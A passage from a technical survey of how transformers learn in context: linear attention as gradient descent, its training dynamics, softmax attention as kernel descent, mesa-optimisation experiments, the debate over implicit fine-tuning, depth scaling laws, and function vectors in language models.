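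Mahankali and colleagues also considered training labels from nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss. This suggests that the architecture largely determines the algorithm. Such a layer can compute little else that is useful from the examples, so a match with gradient descent is weak evidence about which algorithm a larger network would learn.

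For noiseless Gaussian data with unit variance in $D$ dimensions, the optimal learning rate is $N/(N+D+1)$, which is always below 1, and the prediction leaves a fraction $(D+1)/(N+D+1)$ of the variance unexplained. With ten examples in ten dimensions, the rate is 0.48 and the layer leaves 52% of the variance unexplained. With 100 examples, it leaves 10%. Ordinary least squares would make no error in either case.

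If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a single learning rate is a poor compromise. The best layer then multiplies the gradient by a matrix, the preconditioner, as Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, the axes along which they vary independently. The preconditioner rescales the step in direction $i$ by

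$$a_i=\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i+\frac1N\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

On average, the component of $\beta$ in direction $i$ is $\lambda_i\theta_i$, so dividing by $\lambda_i$ would recover $\theta_i$. The additional terms make the step smaller when there are few examples and the estimate is noisy. Suppose there are two directions with variances 4 and 1, and 20 examples. Using the same learning rate of 0.2 for both directions recovers on average 80% of the first coefficient but only 20% of the second. The best preconditioner recovers 90% and 77%.

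A stack of linear layers in which each layer's weights have this form takes one preconditioned step per layer:

$$w_{\ell+1}=w_\ell-A_\ell\nabla L(w_\ell).$$

The optimality results here are weaker. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues proved that the best weights give such steps, but their proof restricts the weights and assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions. For deeper models, they proved that preconditioned descent is a critical point of the training loss, where the slope is zero but the loss need not be at its lowest. Without the main restriction, they found a critical point that corresponds to a generalised GD++. In their experiments, training three-layer models produced the predicted structures with a loss near zero, so these points may well be optimal.

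### What training finds, and in what order

A proof about the lowest point of the loss does not show that training reaches it. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) followed gradient descent from small initial weights to the end of training, and found that the course of training depends on how the model stores its keys and queries.

Theorists often merge the key and query matrices of a head into one. The prediction of a layer with $H$ heads is then

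$$\hat y=\sum_{h=1}^{H}v_h\,\beta^{\top}U_h\,x_q ,$$

where the number $v_h$ comes from the value weights and the matrix $U_h$ from the merged keys and queries. In this model the loss stays on a plateau and then drops once. There are only two kinds of places where training can come to rest: the point at which all these weights are zero, which is unstable, and the set of weights with the lowest loss. At the end of training the layer applies exactly the preconditioner of Ahn and colleagues.

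If the inputs vary equally in all directions and the initial weights are tiny, the prediction at training time $t$ is $\sigma(t)\,\beta\cdot x_q$, where $\sigma(t)$ follows an S-shaped curve from almost zero up to $N/(N+D+1)$. The layer implements one gradient step throughout training, and only the step's learning rate increases. An abrupt drop in the loss, like the one that accompanies the formation of induction heads in language models, can therefore occur in a model that does no matching or copying.

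Real transformers keep keys and queries separate and give each head only a small number of dimensions. With one dimension per head, the formula becomes

$$\hat y=\sum_{h=1}^{H}v_h\,(\beta\cdot k_h)(q_h\cdot x_q).$$

The loss now falls in up to $D$ drops. During each drop, a head aligns with one more principal direction of the inputs, starting with the direction of largest variance, where the training signal is strongest. If training stops on a plateau, the model performs principal component regression, using only the few directions in which the inputs vary most. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four heads, 31 examples and four directions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The theory gives plateaus at losses of about 1.00, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 before a final value of 0.14, and the simulated plateaus matched the theoretical levels. Softmax versions of the two models also showed one drop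 and several drops respectively, but the evidence for these is only experimental.

Other analyses also find learning stages. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* traces them to the covariance of the inputs, and *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a limit in which linear attention only rescales features along fixed principal directions. The stages also depend partly on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies an idealised form of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of a weight update across directions. When trained with this idealised form, the same kind of linear attention layer does not learn one head at a time.

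### Softmax attention and kernel gradient descent

Softmax changes the comparison between the query and the examples. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied this in a classification task. For each prompt they drew a few class vectors at random on the unit sphere, and each input belonged to the class whose vector was closest. The model was given 100 labelled inputs but not the class vectors, and had to classify a new input.

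With linear attention, classification gives almost the same result as regression. Each label is a vector $y_i$ with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct class. With zero initial weights, each of the $C$ classes has probability $1/C$, and one gradient step gives the class scores $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i(x_i\cdot x_q)$, apart from a constant that does not affect the probabilities.

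For softmax attention, the linear model has to act on features $\varphi(x)$ of the input instead of on $x$ itself. One gradient step then replaces the dot product $x_i\cdot x_q$ with a kernel, $k(x_i,x_q)=\varphi(x_i)\cdot\varphi(x_q)$, which measures how similar two inputs are. For a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ and inputs of length one,

$$e^{-\|x_i-x_q\|^2/2\sigma^2}=e^{-1/\sigma^2}\,e^{x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2},$$

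and the last factor is the exponential that softmax attention computes. The scores are

$$c_\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_r e^{x_r\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}} .$$

The denominator has no counterpart in ordinary kernel gradient descent. Dragutinović and colleagues treat it as part of a learning rate that adapts to the context and is smaller when many examples lie close to the query. Training can thus tune both the kernel width and the constant $c_\eta$, whereas linear attention has only $\eta$.

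A trained softmax layer closely matched this formula, and the two numbers were enough to describe it. With the kernel width fixed at a poor value, the adaptive rate did little to help. With a well-chosen width but no adaptive rate, accuracy was almost as high as for the full layer, but the loss was worse because the predictions were less confident. Linear attention had trouble with small, dense classes because many fairly close examples of another class could outweigh even an example identical to the query. Some trained softmax layers used a different strategy, attending to the most distant examples and ruling out their labels.

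The more common strategy, attending to similar examples and passing on their labels, is also roughly what an induction head does. Within one layer, "kernel gradient descent" and "soft copying" describe the same weighted average of labels. This average extrapolates differently from the linear step. In the two-dimensional example above, linear attention with $\eta=2$ correctly predicts 4 for the query $(2,0)$. A softmax head averages the labels 2 and −1, so it cannot exceed 2 unless it scales up all its outputs.

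Several softmax heads together can come closer to the linear step. For small scores $s_i$ with average $\bar s$, the softmax weights are roughly $(1+s_i-\bar s)/N$, which is a constant part plus a linear part. If a second head uses scores of the opposite sign and the layer subtracts its output, the constant parts cancel and the linear parts add. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that training from random weights produces this kind of arrangement, with output weights that sum to zero across heads. The combined heads approximate what the paper calls a debiased gradient descent predictor.

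### Mesa-optimisation in models trained to predict the next token

All of these models were trained on prompts made of examples and a query, whereas language models predict each next token of a text. To get closer to language modelling, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to continue sequences of vectors in which each state is a linear function of the previous one plus noise, $s_{t+1}=Ws_t+\varepsilon_t$. Each sequence had its own matrix $W$. Each neighbouring pair $(s_t,s_{t+1})$ can serve as a regression example, and the best approach is to estimate $W$ from the pairs so far and apply it to the current state.

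They call the process they looked for mesa-optimisation, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for cases where a learned model itself runs an optimiser, separate from the one that trains it. Here the inner optimiser would fit a linear model to the sequence during the forward pass.

When a single linear attention layer received neighbouring states already joined in one token, it learned to implement one gradient step almost exactly. The evidence here is about as strong as in the regression task. In a six-layer linear network, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each head with 16 at almost no loss. The simplified network was still hard to interpret as an algorithm, so they used linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a quantity from the activations. The next state became easier to predict from layer to layer, and so did the inputs multiplied by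 the ideal preconditioner.

Standard transformers with softmax, feedforward blocks and ordinary tokens first had to build the pairs themselves. Their first attention layer did this by copying the previous state into the current position, as in an induction circuit. The later layers worked differently from an induction circuit, which needs a sharp softmax to pick out the best match. If the states had enough dimensions, the researchers could replace any one of these later layers with linear attention and lose little accuracy. Matching similar past states also works badly in many dimensions, because few past states resemble the current one, while least squares is hardly affected. As the context grew longer, networks with three and seven layers improved much as three and seven steps of the theoretical optimiser did.

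After this training, the models could also do regression from examples, a task they had never seen. Their errors rose briefly before they fell, because the models joined every two neighbouring tokens and so also paired each label $y_i$ with the next, unrelated input $x_{i+1}$. Training a separator token to put between the examples improved the results considerably.

These experiments make a good case that next-token training can produce an inner optimiser when least squares is the right way to predict the data. The probes are the weakest part of the evidence, since a network need not use information that a probe can read. The inner objective is only the squared error of a linear model on the sequence so far. Minimising it directly serves the training objective, and the experiments give no evidence of an inner objective that conflicts with training. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues call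 for more work on whether the process occurs outside such controlled settings.

### The dispute over language models

Dai and colleagues (2022) described in-context learning in language models as implicit fine-tuning. Ren and Liu (2023) explain in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* that this claim rests on a general identity. Training a linear layer by gradient descent changes its weights from $W_0$ to $W_0+\sum_i e_ix_i^{\top}$, where $x_i$ is the input of example $i$ and $e_i$ is its error signal. Applying the added sum to a new input is the same as linear attention with the $x_i$ as keys and the $e_i$ as values, so attention to the examples in a prompt looks like a weight update.

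Ren and Liu object that this is mostly a formal resemblance, because it leaves open which loss the update reduces and on which data. They supply both, and they do so for softmax attention, without special weights or token formats. In their version, the keys of the examples are training inputs, the values are labels, and the loss is

$$\mathcal L(W)=-\frac{1}{\eta Z}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_Vx_i)^{\top}\,W\,\varphi(W_Kx_i),$$

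where $Z$ comes from the softmax denominator. One gradient step on $\mathcal L$ reproduces the output of the attention layer.

The equivalence holds for any weights, including random ones, so it cannot be used to distinguish a model that learns in context from one that does not. Moreover, $\mathcal L$ is linear in $W$, so its gradient does not depend on how good the current predictions are. Further steps would repeat the same update and never correct an error. In the regression construction, by contrast, each layer works on the errors left by the previous layer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive another exact equivalence, in which the context acts as a low-rank update of the feedforward weights.

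Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two hypotheses that are often confused. The first is that some transformer weights implement gradient descent, which the constructions prove. The second is that the weights of pretrained language models do so. Their first objection is that most of the supporting experiments used models trained on the same kind of prompt they were tested on, and language models are not trained this way. The mesa-optimisation experiments partly address this objection, although their training sequences were far more uniform than text.

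Another objection is that the hand-built weights are much sparser than those of real models. At the embedding size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero. This difference alone proves little, because von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction, and a rotation of the residual stream turns sparse matrices into dense ones without changing any prediction. It is harder to explain how a model arrives at the factor $\eta/N$, which changes with the number of examples, though softmax attention at least normalises its weights for any $N$.

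The special token format, with input and label in one vector, is also less of an obstacle than it first seemed. In the original regression study, a two-layer network that received inputs and labels as separate tokens learned to merge them in its first layer and then matched one gradient step rather than two. This worked only with softmax in the first layer, and training took about ten times as long. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (Hagiwara, 2025) shows that linear attention with added bias matrices can perform gradient descent for ridge regression with a more natural input format. However, this result is for a modified architecture and doesn't show what standard transformers do.

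The order of the examples provides a sharper test, because full-batch gradient descent averages over all examples and is therefore unaffected by their order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders and compared the spread of its output probabilities with the spread after fine-tuning. The two spreads differed, including when fine-tuning used stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which process examples in sequence.

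This rules out exact full-batch gradient descent as an account of the model's behaviour, but not every gradient-based method. In a language model, each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, so even the simple construction depends on the order of the examples. For the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, with two linear layers and $\eta=0.2$, full-batch descent reaches a slope of 1.20. Under the language model's restriction, the slope is 1.26 in the given order and 1.28 in the reverse order.

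*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* raises a different problem for implicit fine-tuning, which is how information flows between layers. In ordinary fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on the output error, which travels back through all the later layers. In a forward pass, an early layer has no access to what later layers will compute. The paper therefore proposes a variant of gradient descent in which a layer's update does not depend on later layers. The regression constructions avoid the problem because the labels are present from the first layer, so each layer can compute its errors without later layers.

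Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning of the whole model and of selected parts. The two methods changed the output distribution differently, and the size of the difference varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Their comparison is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis of implicit fine-tuning, in which the prompt acts like an update to the model's own weights. It tests the constructions of von Oswald and colleagues less directly, because there the model that learns is a small linear one that exists only in the activations.

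## What repeated attention layers add in linear regression

A layer of linear attention can take one gradient step on the examples in a prompt, and a stack of them can take one step per layer. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2026), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, worked out how much the extra steps help when both the number of examples $N$ and the input dimension $D$ are large. Depth helps only when the context is short if the inputs in every training prompt have the same covariance, but it helps at any context length if the covariance changes from prompt to prompt.

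### The error after L layers

As in the stacked construction above, only the labels change from layer to layer. All $L$ layers share one preconditioner, a matrix $\Gamma$ that combines the attention weights, and each layer takes a step of size $1/L$. Let $w_\ell$ be the regression weights that the stack has implicitly reached after $\ell$ layers, starting from $w_0=0$. If the labels contain no noise, the error left on example $i$ is $(\theta-w_\ell)\cdot x_i$, and the next layer gives

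$$w_{\ell+1}=w_\ell+\frac1L\,\Gamma\,\hat\Sigma\,(\theta-w_\ell),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_ix_i^{\top}.$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the sample covariance, which describes how the inputs in this particular prompt are spread out. Subtracting both sides from $\theta$ shows that every layer multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix, so after $L$ layers

$$\theta-w_L=\Big(I-\frac{\Gamma\hat\Sigma}{L}\Big)^{L}\theta .$$

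If $\Gamma\hat\Sigma/L$ were the identity matrix, the first layer would remove the whole error. This can't hold for every prompt, because $\Gamma$ is fixed after training while $\hat\Sigma$ varies between prompts. Along a direction in which $\Gamma\hat\Sigma/L$ has eigenvalue $\mu$, each layer multiplies the error by $1-\mu$. The error shrinks if $\mu$ is between 0 and 2, and grows if $\mu$ is negative or greater than 2.

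### Isotropic inputs

In the simplest setting, the inputs and the regression weights vary equally in all directions. Training from zero then keeps $\Gamma$ proportional to the identity, $\Gamma=\gamma I$, so there is only one number to learn. If a model that always predicts zero has a loss of 1, the loss of the stack is

$$\mathcal L=\Big\langle\Big(1-\frac{\gamma\lambda}{L}\Big)^{2L}\Big\rangle ,$$

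where the angle brackets average over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $\hat\Sigma$. Their distribution depends only on the ratio $\alpha=N/D$. Their mean is 1 and the mean of their squares is $1+1/\alpha$, so for one layer the loss is

$$\mathcal L=1-2\gamma+\Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)\gamma^2 .$$

It is lowest at $\gamma=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, where it equals $1/(1+\alpha)$. These are the limits of the earlier one-layer results for large $D$, and at $\alpha=1$ the layer leaves half of the variance unexplained. (The first preprint of the paper gives $(1+\alpha)^{-2}$ for one layer. That is the squared distance between $\Gamma$ and the identity, which leaves out the random variation of $\hat\Sigma$.)

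For $\alpha=1$, the average has an exact form at any depth. The best value of $\gamma/L$ is always $1/2$, and the loss is $\binom{2L}{L}/4^L$:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at $\alpha=1$ | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The loss tends to zero as $1/\sqrt{\pi L}$, so halving it takes four times as many layers. Convergence is slow because the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ range from almost 0 to almost 4, although the underlying distribution is the same in all directions. With $\gamma/L=1/2$, each layer halves the error in a direction with eigenvalue 1 but removes only 0.5% of it in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01. A larger step would shrink the error faster in directions with small eigenvalues, but would make it grow in those with eigenvalues near 4.

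Longer contexts make the eigenvalues more equal. One layer has a loss of 0.2 with four examples per dimension and 0.01 with a hundred. With an unlimited context, all eigenvalues are 1, and a single layer with $\gamma=1$ makes no error. With fewer examples than dimensions, some directions do not occur in the prompt, so the loss cannot fall below $1-\alpha$ at any depth. At $\alpha=0.5$, the loss is 0.67 with one layer and 0.5 with infinitely many. Noise in the labels further limits the benefit of depth, because additional layers also fit the noise.

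### One covariance for all prompts

In the second setting, the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, but their covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every prompt, so training can store its inverse in the weights. With a long context, $\hat\Sigma$ is close to $\Sigma$, and a single layer with $\Gamma=\Sigma^{-1}$ removes the whole error. In a deeper stack, training leads to $\Gamma=L\,\Sigma^{-1}$, and the first layer already removes the whole error. With a short context, $\hat\Sigma$ differs from $\Sigma$ by chance, and additional layers help for the same reason as in the isotropic case.

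This solution fails on inputs with a different covariance $\Sigma'$, because the error is then

$$\theta-w_L=(I-\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma')^{L}\,\theta .$$

Suppose the input variances along two directions are 4 and 1 in training but 1 and 4 in a test prompt. In the first direction, each layer's step is four times too small and leaves 75% of the error. In the second, each step is four times too large and multiplies the error by $-3$. Compared with always predicting zero, the loss is about seven times as high with one layer and about 5,000 times as high with four.

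When the test covariance is a rotated version of the training covariance, extra layers in this example eventually correct the error if the rotation is below about 28 degrees and amplify it if the rotation is larger. In experiments by Bordelon and colleagues, the loss rose at every depth as they rotated the test covariance further from the training covariance.

### A new covariance in every prompt

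The third setting includes such rotations in the training data. The variances along the principal directions stay the same, but each prompt has its own random directions. A fixed matrix can no longer store the inverse covariance, because a direction that needs a small step in one prompt may need a large one in the next. Training from zero again gives $\Gamma=\gamma I$, which is plain gradient descent with one learning rate for all directions.

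With an unlimited context and variances of 4 and 1, the best single step now leaves 11% of the variance of the labels unexplained. Two equal steps leave 4.8%, and four leave 0.7%. One layer would leave none if the directions were fixed, so the advantage of the deeper model is that it can handle any rotation. More examples would not reduce the error, because $\hat\Sigma$ is already exact and the model lacks only the steps needed to apply its inverse.

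With only two directions, the loss falls exponentially with depth. Real data have many directions with widely different variances, and Bordelon and colleagues assume that such data follow two power laws. The input variance in direction $k$ falls as $\lambda_k\propto k^{-\nu}$. The share of the label variance from directions beyond the $k$-th falls as $k^{-\nu\kappa}$, so a smaller $\kappa$ means that low-variance directions account for more of the label variance.

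The largest variance limits the step size to about $1/\lambda_1$. After $L$ layers, the squared error in direction $k$ is about $e^{-2L\lambda_k/\lambda_1}$ times its initial value, so the stack has learned little about directions whose variance is well below $\lambda_1/L$. These are roughly the directions beyond $k=L^{1/\nu}$, and their share of the label variance is $L^{-\kappa}$. For $\nu=2$, a model needs four times as many layers to learn twice as many directions.

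Training time $t$, the width $W$ (the number of input features available to the model) and the context length limit the model in similar ways. Together they give the scaling law

$$\mathcal L\approx c_t\,t^{-\kappa/(2+\kappa)}+c_W\,W^{-\nu\kappa}+c_L\,L^{-\kappa}+c_N\,N^{-\nu\kappa}.$$

Each term describes the loss that remains if the other three resources are unlimited. The width and context terms have the same exponent because the model can learn at most $W$ directions with $W$ features and at most $N$ with $N$ examples. The time term arises because $\gamma$ grows slowly during training, as $t^{1/(2+\kappa)}$. For a fixed amount of computation, the best depth grows as $W^\nu$, because otherwise either width or depth becomes the bottleneck.

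The law's exponents hold for the reduced model with a single matrix $\Gamma$. If training adjusts the key, query, value and input matrices separately while the label weights stay fixed, the time exponent becomes $5\kappa/(5\kappa+2)$, but the depth exponent stays the same. Bordelon and colleagues also found that depth lowered the loss of softmax models trained with Adam, with and without feedforward blocks. These experiments support the general trend more than the exact exponents.

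### Softmax layers that copy or average

Softmax layers can also take repeated gradient steps if their attention stays broad. For Gaussian inputs and a long context, the average of the labels, weighted in proportion to $e^{x_i\cdot x_q/\sqrt D}$, approaches $\theta\cdot\Sigma x_q/\sqrt D$, which is the prediction after one gradient step. Xu and Fang (2026) prove this in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* and stack such heads so that each one works on the errors left by the one before. They set the weights of an eight-layer stack by hand, and with a few hundred examples its predictions matched those of eight gradient steps almost exactly. But the learning rate was only 0.01. Unless the inputs have a large variance, eight steps that small hardly differ from one step eight times as large, so the experiment is a weak test of repeated correction.

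Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, studied tasks where sharp attention helps. They kept the randomly rotated covariances and noiseless labels, but in their first task the query is identical to one of the inputs in the context, so the model only has to copy that example's label. They motivate the task as the limit of regression with an unlimited context, in which some example always lies very close to the query. But the number of random examples needed for a close match grows exponentially with the dimension, so the task tests copying more than ordinary regression.

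The linear attention models improved with depth according to a power law, and faster than the formula $L^{-\kappa}$ predicts. With $\kappa=1.5$, the measured exponent was 1.99. In all seven settings it lay between $\kappa$ and $2\kappa$, the exponent that Peng and colleagues derive for the best possible combination of $L$ steps. The formula assumes that all layers take the same step, but these models had separate key and query matrices in each layer, so their steps could differ. In the example with variances 4 and 1, a layer with step size 1/4 removes the error in the first direction and a layer with step size 1 removes it in the second. Together they solve the problem, whereas two identical layers leave 4.8% of the variance. Bordelon and colleagues also analysed layers with separate step sizes, but training by gradient descent keeps the step sizes equal if they start out equal.

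A single softmax layer solved the copying task for every covariance tested, so more layers could not improve the result. During training, the layer's queries and keys grew larger, which sharpened the softmax until almost all the attention fell on the matching example.

In the second task, the model must predict the average label of the two examples whose inputs are most similar to the query, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. One layer can compute the part of the target that depends only on the query, which is roughly proportional to $\theta\cdot\Sigma x_q$. The rest depends on which two inputs in the prompt are most similar to the query, and linear attention can't identify them. Softmax attention did much better. In one setting, its loss levelled off at about 1.3, compared with 23 for linear attention. The excess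 loss above this plateau fell roughly as $1/L$, regardless of the covariance.

### Shared error and error that averages out

Peng and colleagues explain the $1/L$ decline by treating the layers as an ensemble, a group of predictors whose outputs the model averages. In their basic softmax model, every layer reads the same unchanged examples and makes its own prediction $f_\ell$, and the final output is the mean of the $L$ predictions. If $y^*$ is the correct answer and $e_\ell=f_\ell-y^*$ is the error of layer $\ell$, the loss is

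$$\Big\langle\Big(\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}e_\ell\Big)^2\Big\rangle=\frac{A}{L}+\frac{L-1}{L}\,C=C+\frac{A-C}{L}.$$

Here $A$ is the average squared error of a single layer, and $C$ is the average product of the errors of two different layers. Expanding the square into $L$ squared errors and $L(L-1)$ products gives the first equality. The difference $A-C$ is half the mean squared disagreement between two layers. If $A=4$ and $C=1$, the loss is 4 with one layer, 2.5 with two and 1.3 with ten, and it never falls below 1.

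The layers share part of their error because a softmax is poorly suited to selecting exactly two examples. If the scores of the three best matches are evenly spaced, the attention weight falls by the same factor from the first to the second as from the second to the third, so no rescaling of the scores can give the first two equal weight and exclude the third. Other errors differ from layer to layer because each layer has its own keys and queries. In a test on 10,240 new prompts, a one-layer model selected the right examples slightly better than a 256-layer model on the easiest prompts, but much worse on the hardest ones.

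The decomposition holds for any set of predictors, but it produces a $1/L$ law only if $A$ and $C$ settle to constants as the model gets deeper. Peng and colleagues measured both and found that they do. They also found that $C$ approaches its limit from below, with a gap that shrinks as about $1/L$. The layers' errors therefore become more alike as the model gets deeper, which cancels part of the gain from averaging.

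The ensemble account relies on strong simplifications. Inputs and labels travel in separate streams, all layers share one value matrix, and only the query position receives information from attention. As a result, no layer uses the output of an earlier one, and a single layer with $L$ heads could do the same computation. Depth in this model is the number of independent attempts at selecting the right examples. In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, by contrast, the order of computation matters because each layer depends on the errors left by the previous one.

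Peng and colleagues relaxed the simplifications one at a time. With a single stream for inputs and labels, or with separate value matrices, the loss still fell at roughly the same rate beyond moderate depth, though they tested these versions only on isotropic data and at smaller depths. The effect of letting the examples update each other depended on the task. When the task was to average the two best matches, each example attended almost only to itself, so the updates added little and the $1/L$ trend remained. When the task was to average the sixteen best matches, the loss without these updates kept falling with depth, with exponents of about 0.8 to 0.9. With the updates, the examples exchanged information widely and the layers could build on each other's results, so a few layers were enough to reach the lowest loss and the model no longer needed a large ensemble.

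### Repeated steps and averaging in language models

There is some evidence for a similar law in language models. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training data to about 200 results from Chinchilla, a family of language models from 2022. The depth term fell as a power of depth, with an exponent of $1.2\pm0.3$. In the Pythia family, most of the middle layers changed the residual stream by similar small amounts, and successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers probably reduce error by averaging, perhaps within groups of layers that share a function.

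These results concern text prediction in general, not in-context learning specifically. An exponent near 1 does not establish averaging, because repeated gradient steps also give a loss proportional to $1/L$ when $\kappa=1$. Such a law does not require softmax attention either, since Liu and colleagues obtained it in small residual networks with only feedforward blocks. They also point out that earlier work found language models to be robust to deleting or swapping layers, as an ensemble would be. But the reduced model of Bordelon and colleagues would be robust too, because its steps all use the same matrix, so swapping them changes nothing and removing one of many does little harm.

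A patching experiment could better distinguish the two accounts. If later layers correct the errors of earlier ones, replacing the examples' activations in a late layer with those from the first layer should make the prediction less accurate. In a pure ensemble, the replacement should make no difference, because every layer can use the original examples. A less accurate prediction would fit gradient descent, but it would also fit the adaptive inference that Raj and Reddy propose, in which later layers extract different information from the examples depending on what earlier layers have extracted.

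## Function vectors in language models

To complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early: late, big:", a language model must use the relation between the words in each pair. In 2023, two groups independently found that a single vector at the last token of such a prompt can encode the task. Inserting this vector while the model processes "big:" without any examples often makes the model answer "small".

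### Extracting the vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a crude version of the experiment in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a single word without examples. The model then produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. Since the residual stream also holds much that has nothing to do with the task, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task information. Their procedure has three steps:

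1. Score every head with the patching test described earlier: insert its average output from intact prompts that the model answers correctly into runs on shuffled prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
2. Average this rise over all prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the largest average.
3. Add up the average outputs of the selected heads for one task.

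The result is the function vector for task $t$,

$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j},$$

where $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal A$ is the set of selected heads. The set is the same for every task, and only the averages differ.

Todd and colleagues used ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, mostly in the early-middle layers. These heads attend mainly to the outputs of the examples, such as "cold" and "short". An induction head would do the same here, but not all of the ten behave like induction heads on other texts with repeated tokens. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) blocks attention between the examples to study how they combine into one vector.

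To test the vector, Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They did this in prompts with shuffled labels and in prompts with no examples at all. The table shows the average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French:

| Model | Shuffled labels | With vector | No examples | With vector |
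|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. In GPT-J, the vector could therefore replace the examples for a little over half of those queries. Adding the average of the whole residual stream in the same way gave only 10% accuracy without examples. On 34 further tasks, the function vector reached 46% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2.

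### What the vector does in later layers

The function vector works in early and middle layers, but its effect drops sharply in late ones. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a nonlinear computation in the layers that follow, because a vector that only pushed the output towards certain words should still work near the end of the network. Antonyms show why a simple shift is not enough. If adding a vector $v$ to the embedding of "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then adding it twice would change nothing, so $2v=0$ and $v$ would have to be zero.

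A function vector also contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted function vectors directly into word probabilities, the vector for capital cities gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the antonym vector gave words such as "lesser" and "negate". They then built a new vector that matched the probabilities of the top 100 words. On the antonym task, the new vector reached 5% accuracy, compared with 48% for the original. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) measures this gap between a function vector's effect and the words it decodes to across several models and tasks.

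A function vector can trigger its task in text very different from the prompts it was extracted from. Given the text 'The word "x", means', with a query word in place of x, GPT-J continued with the antonym in 1.5% of cases without the antonym vector and in 55% with it. The vector for French translation sometimes made the model switch to French for the rest of the sentence.

Some vectors can also be added and subtracted. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another to copy the last, and a third to name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the three vectors to obtain one for the capital of the last item:

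$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{last copy}}+v_{\text{first capital}}-v_{\text{first copy}} .$$

This vector was correct 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from the combined task and 32% for a prompt with ten examples. The same arithmetic failed when the task was to give the last item's antonym (7% correct) or its French translation (6%), so it works only for some tasks.

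### Replacing the whole residual stream

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the early layers compress the examples into a vector and the later layers apply it to the query. They tested this by copying the entire residual stream at one layer, rather than looking for individual heads.

In an ordinary prompt, the state at the last token depends on the query as well as the examples. The researchers therefore used an unrelated dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and saved the state of the last arrow after layer $L$. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's state after layer $L$ with the saved one. This second prompt contained no examples, so any information about the task had to come from the saved state. The later layers could still get the query from the position of "Corn".

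Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with single-token answers, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. They chose the best layer for each model using separate data, and it always lay at a similar intermediate depth. The models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt, compared with 10–20% with neither examples nor an inserted state. These results look better than the 58% for GPT-J above, but the tasks were different, and replacing the state removes anything at that position that might interfere with the task, whereas adding a vector leaves it in place.

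Copying the residual stream is simpler than selecting heads, but it does not show which components produced the copied state. Both methods yield function vectors, although Hendel and colleagues use the term "task vector". Where the difference matters below, "head-based" refers to a sum of head outputs and "whole-state" to a copy of the residual stream.

### Which heads the model normally uses

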